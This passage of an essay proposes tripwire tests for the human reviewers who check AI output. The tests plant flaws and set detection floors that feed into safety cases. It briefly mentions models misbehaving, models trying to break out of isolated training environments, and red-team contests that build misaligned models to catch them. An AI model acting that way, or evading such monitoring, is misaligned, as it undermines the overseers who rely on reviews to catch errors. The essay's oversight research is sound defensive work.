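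No longer training on the reviewers' verdicts protects the next model from learning to produce errors that reviewers approve, but it doesn't fix errors that have already reached a product. The company should also set aside the verdicts made since the last successful test, because nobody knows exactly when the reviewers' performance began to decline. Experts could recheck some of these verdicts and return the sound ones to the training data.

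Pausing deployment gives the company time but doesn't fix the problem. Returning to an earlier model may work better if the reviewers could reliably check that model's output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends setting concrete failure thresholds for stopping or reversing a release, and minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions.

If regular use of AI has weakened reviewers' skills, none of these measures will restore them. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, which would give reviewers practice. Rebuilding skills this way probably takes months, so the company would also need one of the faster measures.

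Before lifting any measure, the company has to test again with new flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay is a sensible first check, but like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, it is weak evidence about other kinds of failure. Reviewers are even more likely than safeguards to do well on old cases, because they may remember them.

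### How a tripwire supports a safety case

A detection rate is much more useful as part of a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI now uses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further in one respect by calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, although it treats full safety cases as a future goal.

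In a safety case for an AI that writes security code, the developer might argue that dangerous changes will rarely reach the product, partly because reviewers catch most of them. If the reviewers get worse, that conclusion may no longer hold, even if the model hasn't changed. A tripwire is a test result, chosen in advance, at which the developer can no longer rely on the reviewers in its argument.

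*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases proposed for AI with those in older industries, such as Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers in these industries develop the safety case along with the system and update it throughout the system's life, whereas AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. Quarterly tests of reviewers would help keep a safety case current, because each test could contradict it.

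They also criticise an AI safety case that supports a claim with evidence but omits the argument connecting the two. Catching 90 of 100 planted bugs is evidence that few dangerous changes will escape, but a developer also has to argue that the planted bugs resemble natural ones, that reviewers behave the same way when no test is running, and that rejected changes stay out of the product. Gaube and colleagues make the related point that overseers in general need the power to intervene as well as the understanding to see when it's necessary.

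Feakins and colleagues might object to a fixed 80% floor, because they think turning safety arguments into rigid standards defeats the purpose of a flexible method. The developer can meet this objection by revising the floor whenever the argument changes, except during a failure.

Anthropic has published three hypothetical safety cases for advanced models, and thinks none fully succeeds. Two include a contest in which one team builds a misaligned model and another tries to catch it. Anthropic notes that it's unclear what should count as winning, because the catching team might lose a round, improve its methods and then win every later round only because it had adapted to a small set of models. Reviewers could likewise pass a tripwire test only because they had adapted to a small set of flaws, which is another reason to require new flaws in every test.

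### Objections

Developers could pass by setting easy tests. An outside tester makes this harder, and could also give each set of flaws to an independent panel of programmers to check their difficulty. If the panel's detection rate jumped from 80% to 95%, the flaws would probably have become easier to find. Outsiders can also find problems a company has missed, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

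The tester's independence depends on its contract. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. A count of planted and caught flaws reveals few trade secrets, so a company would have little excuse for withholding it.

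Commercial pressure might also move the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Next Web reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new rules may be stricter, but the timing shows that a company can start rewriting its rules when a model is close to triggering them.

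OpenAI says that pausing its own training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (InfoCom). It argues that shared standards would remove this disadvantage. Companies could agree more easily on a minimum number of flaws that reviewers must catch than on a limit on model capability, since they can all count caught flaws in the same way. The flaws would have to be similarly hard to catch at each company. Unless a law or contract enforces it, the sample clause can't stop a determined company from abandoning it, but it can make the change public.

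Passing the test might give false comfort. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A good test score could easily add to that confidence. Even reviewers who meet an 80% floor may miss one planted flaw in five, and they may do worse on natural errors. A developer should never treat a pass as a reason to remove another safeguard.

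Finally, other safeguards may make human detection less important. OpenAI uses several layers of protection to depend less on any one. During training, for example, it runs models in isolated environments without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. If a model can't reach the outside world, an attempt that a reviewer misses does much less harm.

This objection is partly right, and the formula for the floor accounts for it. But isolation doesn't correct a wrong training label or a bug that a reviewer approved for release. Some automated safeguards also depend on human judgement. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, the developer tests a classifier that detects harmful behaviour against human labels. If the people labelling missed the subtle cases, the classifier could miss them too and still score well.

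A developer that relies mainly on other safeguards could set a lower floor and publish its estimate of how many missed errors those safeguards stop. It would then also need to test that estimate by planting flaws its reviewers are known to miss.
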